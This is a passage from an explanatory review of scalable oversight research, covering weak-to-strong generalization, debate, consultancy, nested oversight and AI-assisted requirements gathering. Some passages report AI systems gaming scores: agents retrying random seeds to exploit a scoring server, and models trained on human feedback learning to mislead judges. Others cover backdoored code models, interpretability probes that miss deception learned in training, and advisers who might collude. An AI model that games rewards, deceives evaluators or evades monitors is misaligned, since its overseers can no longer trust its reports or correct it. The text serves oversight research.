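Hiding the story from the reward model is a fair way to imitate a judge who can't check the answer. Hiding it from the answering model too is harder to defend, because the worry is about AI that has knowledge its judges lack, and this model mostly had no way to determine the answer. Neither team ran the better test, which would show the story to the answering model but not to the reward model.

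The programming result has held up better. The study's code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense writing, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. The 2024 study is decent evidence that a model rewarded for passing easy checks can learn to pass people's easy checks without doing better work, but it provides little evidence about how often larger and newer models do this.

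### A small model teaches a larger one

OpenAI's superalignment team took people out of the test altogether. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on right answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained a much larger model on those labels, and then trained another copy of the large model on the right answers to see how well it could have done. Their measure was

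$$\frac{\text{large model taught by small model}-\text{small model}}{\text{large model taught with right answers}-\text{small model}}.$$

This measure is the share of the gap closed between the small model, which serves as the non-expert, and a well-supervised model, which serves as the upper limit, as in Cotra's design.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half of the gap between that model's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, the stronger model closed almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could close more than 40 percent when teacher and student were closer in size. On the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, it closed only about 10 percent. That last result matters most for RLHF, and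 Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF without further work will probably scale poorly to models that outperform people.

A student model can do better than its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are hard to copy. Suppose the teacher mislabels 200 of 1,000 examples. If those mistakes follow no pattern, a large student model that has already learned the subject may learn the right answers more easily than the mistakes. But if the teacher always prefers the longer answer, the student can learn that preference instead. Human mistakes often have such patterns. In 2019, for example, OpenAI's labelers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences.

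Burns and colleagues found signs of this copying. On the ChatGPT comparisons, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its real accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. The researchers could have stopped training at the peak only by checking the correct answers, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability.

Also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's, gave much better results on the language benchmarks. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. The method works when the student's own answers are better than the teacher's. It would not protect against a student that was confident and wrong, or one that had learned the wrong goal.

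The researchers give two reasons the real problem may be harder. First, future models will probably understand people very well, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of a small model. A model that did this would be the human simulator described in the report on eliciting latent knowledge. Second, GPT-4 had read a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, but no such text exists for abilities that no person has.

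### Claude agents search for better methods

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt in April 2026 to have AI improve on these methods. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 4 billion to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and closed 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings, and closed 97 percent at a cost of about $18,000.

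The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and a server that held the right answers returned a score each time. This is very different from a test that keeps the experts out until the end. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents exploited the scores, for instance by repeating a method with different random starting points and keeping the luckiest result. Results on tasks the agents hadn't worked on are better evidence. After the researchers adjusted its settings, the best method closed 94 percent of the gap in checking mathematics and 47 percent in checking code. The second best closed 75 percent in mathematics but made the results on code worse.

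Some agents bypassed the teacher. In mathematics, one had the student pick the most common answer. In coding, another ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic disqualified these entries. Running a program is a sensible way to check it, and it counted as cheating only because the coding task stood in for work that nobody can check.

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own production system. The method estimates where the teacher is probably wrong, corrects those labels with the student's first impressions, and trains the student on the corrected labels. It had come close to a perfect score on another pair of models, but here it improved the result by only half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that Sonnet 4's first impressions of this data were too weak to correct much, and suspect that their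 way of eliciting those impressions was too crude.

### Debate and the judge's missing information

After the disappointing debates of 2022, researchers changed the setup and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single human or AI consultant argues for an answer and answers the judge's questions. Michael and colleagues made this comparison in 2023, and Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues did so in 2024. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which summarizes the three studies, human and AI judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' mistakes came from the consultant hiding relevant evidence.

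This comparison somewhat favors debate, because a judge who always believes such a consultant is right only half the time, while every debate includes someone defending the truth. If an AI adviser is right 90 percent of the time, a judge who always believes it will also be right 90 percent of the time, so debate can improve the judge's accuracy much less.

Debate should help most when the judge lacks facts that the debaters have. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the judges couldn't read the whole story, but a tool confirmed whether each quotation was genuine. If one debater leaves out an awkward passage, the other has an incentive to quote it, and the judge can trust the quotation without trusting the debater. This works less well when the judge has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning, because there is no passage to quote and the judge has to decide which of two difficult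 arguments is sound. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that Kenton and colleagues found that weak AI judges could assess stronger models under some conditions but not others.

In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. On related topics, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but this change was not statistically significant. Judges who were very confident after the debate were more often right, which is encouraging given the confident mistakes in Anthropic's 2022 experiment. When weaker language models acted as judges, the effect ranged from a clear improvement to a decline, and most settings produced no gain comparable to the human judges'. These results suggest that the quick tests with weak models that Bowman had considered could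 lead researchers to reject a method that works for people.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating, and the judge assessed the conclusion they reached together. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3 percent better than with debate, while two groups of stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse. The proposed explanation is that strong judges can learn from opposing arguments, but weak judges find it easier to check an agreed conclusion. However, two advisers who share a mistake, or who both want to mislead, could agree on something false, and the weakest judges are the least likely to notice.

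Most of these experiments measured whether debate helps a judge find the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tested a setup closer to training, in which a weak judge scored a stronger model's answers after seeing only the answer, hearing a consultant, or hearing a debate. The scores were more useful after a debate. This is encouraging, but a model trained on these scores for a long time might still learn to exploit the remaining errors in them.

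### Crossing a large gap in small steps

In 2025, Engels and colleagues studied how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI it oversees. They used four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a game about hidden flaws in code, and a war game. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, oversight at a given gap succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

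They were interested in nested oversight, in which one model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next, much as in recursive reward modeling. Suppose that a single large step succeeds half of the time and each of four smaller steps succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, all four succeed with probability

$$0.9^4\approx 0.66.$$

The small steps are clearly better here, but the chain still fails about one time in three. The best number of steps depends on how quickly success improves as the gap shrinks.

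Burns and colleagues had tried this in 2023 by placing two models of intermediate size between teacher and student. It helped considerably on chess puzzles, where a large gap between the two had been the main difficulty. It helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on the ChatGPT comparisons, because in both cases the student learned poorly even when the gap was small.

### Non-experts who direct AI coding

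*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi et al., February 2026) applied sandwiching to people who describe the software they want and leave the programming to AI. These people may not know which details matter, and they can't judge the code. Wentworth had illustrated the same problem in 2021 with product designers and programmers.

Their system divides the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options for each one, instead of holding an open conversation. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care," and each answer changes the questions that follow. At the end, the AI writes a requirements document, which describes what the website should do but not how to program it. The researchers scored the documents for 37 projects by the share of the user's intended requirements that each one met.

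| Model writing the document | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Small decisions | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% | 30% |

The last column compares small decisions with ordinary conversation and uses a perfect document as the expert's result. The 54 percent improvement that Zhou and colleagues report is Gemini's rise from 35.9 to 55.4. But Gemini's documents were worse after ordinary conversation than after none. Compared with no conversation, small decisions improved the documents by about 19 percent for Gemini and under 4 percent for Claude. The researchers describe the documents as expert-level, but they didn't compare them with any that experts had written.

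The users were also mostly simulated. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert, working from a description of the finished website, and a Qwen model usually did the expert's scoring. Real people rarely have such a clear idea of what they want. The researchers hired one non-expert for ten projects with GPT-5, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions.

Training the model that asks the questions, with a reward when users said "don't care" less often, raised the average score only from 52.7 to 53.6 percent. Adding the expert's scores to the reward raised it to 55.9 percent. The first reward is a proxy, since a model could earn it by asking only about things users enjoy discussing. Using the expert's scores gives the non-expert's system the expert help that sandwiching is supposed to withhold.

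This study is about finding out what people want before the AI starts work. An AI judge found that websites built by Claude Opus 4.5 met 65.6 percent of the requirements when the system had asked its questions first and 33.8 percent when it hadn't. But the researchers leave supervision of the code itself for later, so a user could get exactly the features they asked for along with a security hole they can't see.

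### When models pass the experts

Sandwiching needs someone who knows better than the model. Once nobody does, an expert's verdict can become misleading. Suppose that experts answer 90 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a model answers 95 percent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$0.90\times0.95+0.10\times0.05=0.86.$$

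Graded against the experts' answers, the model scores 86 percent. A worse model that copied the experts, mistakes included, would score 100 percent. Training on the experts' answers would therefore push the better model toward their mistakes.

Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by making the judge weaker. Burns and colleagues used a small model as the judge, the debate researchers withheld the story from the judge, and OpenAI had programmers plant the bugs that CriticGPT was meant to find. In each case somebody still has the answers, which makes careful experiments possible on models of any strength, but the tasks remain ones that people can already check. Researchers can only extrapolate from these results to tasks that people cannot check.

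Cotra suggested three checks for this situation in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. One was to give ordinary people and top experts the same AI help and see whether they train equally good models. None of the studies above ran this comparison with people, but the weak-to-strong experiments come close because they used teacher models of several sizes. With simple training, better teachers generally produced better students, so expertise still mattered a great deal. Rewarding students for confidence reduced the difference on many language tasks, where even the smallest teachers produced students nearly as good as those trained on correct answers.

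Cotra also suggested checking a model against what happened later. The closest recent work to this is Anthropic's test with Claude Sonnet 4, which tried a method again under new conditions. An impressive earlier result didn't carry over, and Anthropic could see this because it could still measure success on the new task.

Her third suggestion was to look inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried a similar approach in 2024, using a method that detects flawed code by reading a model's internal activity. The method scored 99.3 percent, on a scale where guessing scores 50, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code when it saw a trigger. It did little better than guessing on a model that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people. Possibly the second model didn't represent its mistakes as mistakes, so there was nothing to detect. Either way, the method's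 success on a deliberately planted failure was a poor guide to how it would do on one that arose in ordinary training.

Some work doesn't need an expert judge. Cotra left Go out of her proposal for this reason, and formal proof is another example. When an AI writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a simple program checks every step, so people can rely on the result even if no mathematician could have found the proof or can easily follow it. It hardly matters how much more capable the AI is than the checker. By 2026 this ease of checking had become a good reason to give AI problems with a clear score. Anthropic had its agents work on weak-to-strong training partly for this reason, but said that most alignment problems are much less neat. It hoped that better methods from clearly scored problems could later help train AI on fuzzier ones.

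A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Many mathematicians can read the statement of a famous theorem and agree that it does. It is much harder to state formally that a company's software is safe or that a policy will do more good than harm. An AI could prove that Wentworth's fusion generator meets every condition on a list, but the proof wouldn't cover a danger nobody had thought to list.
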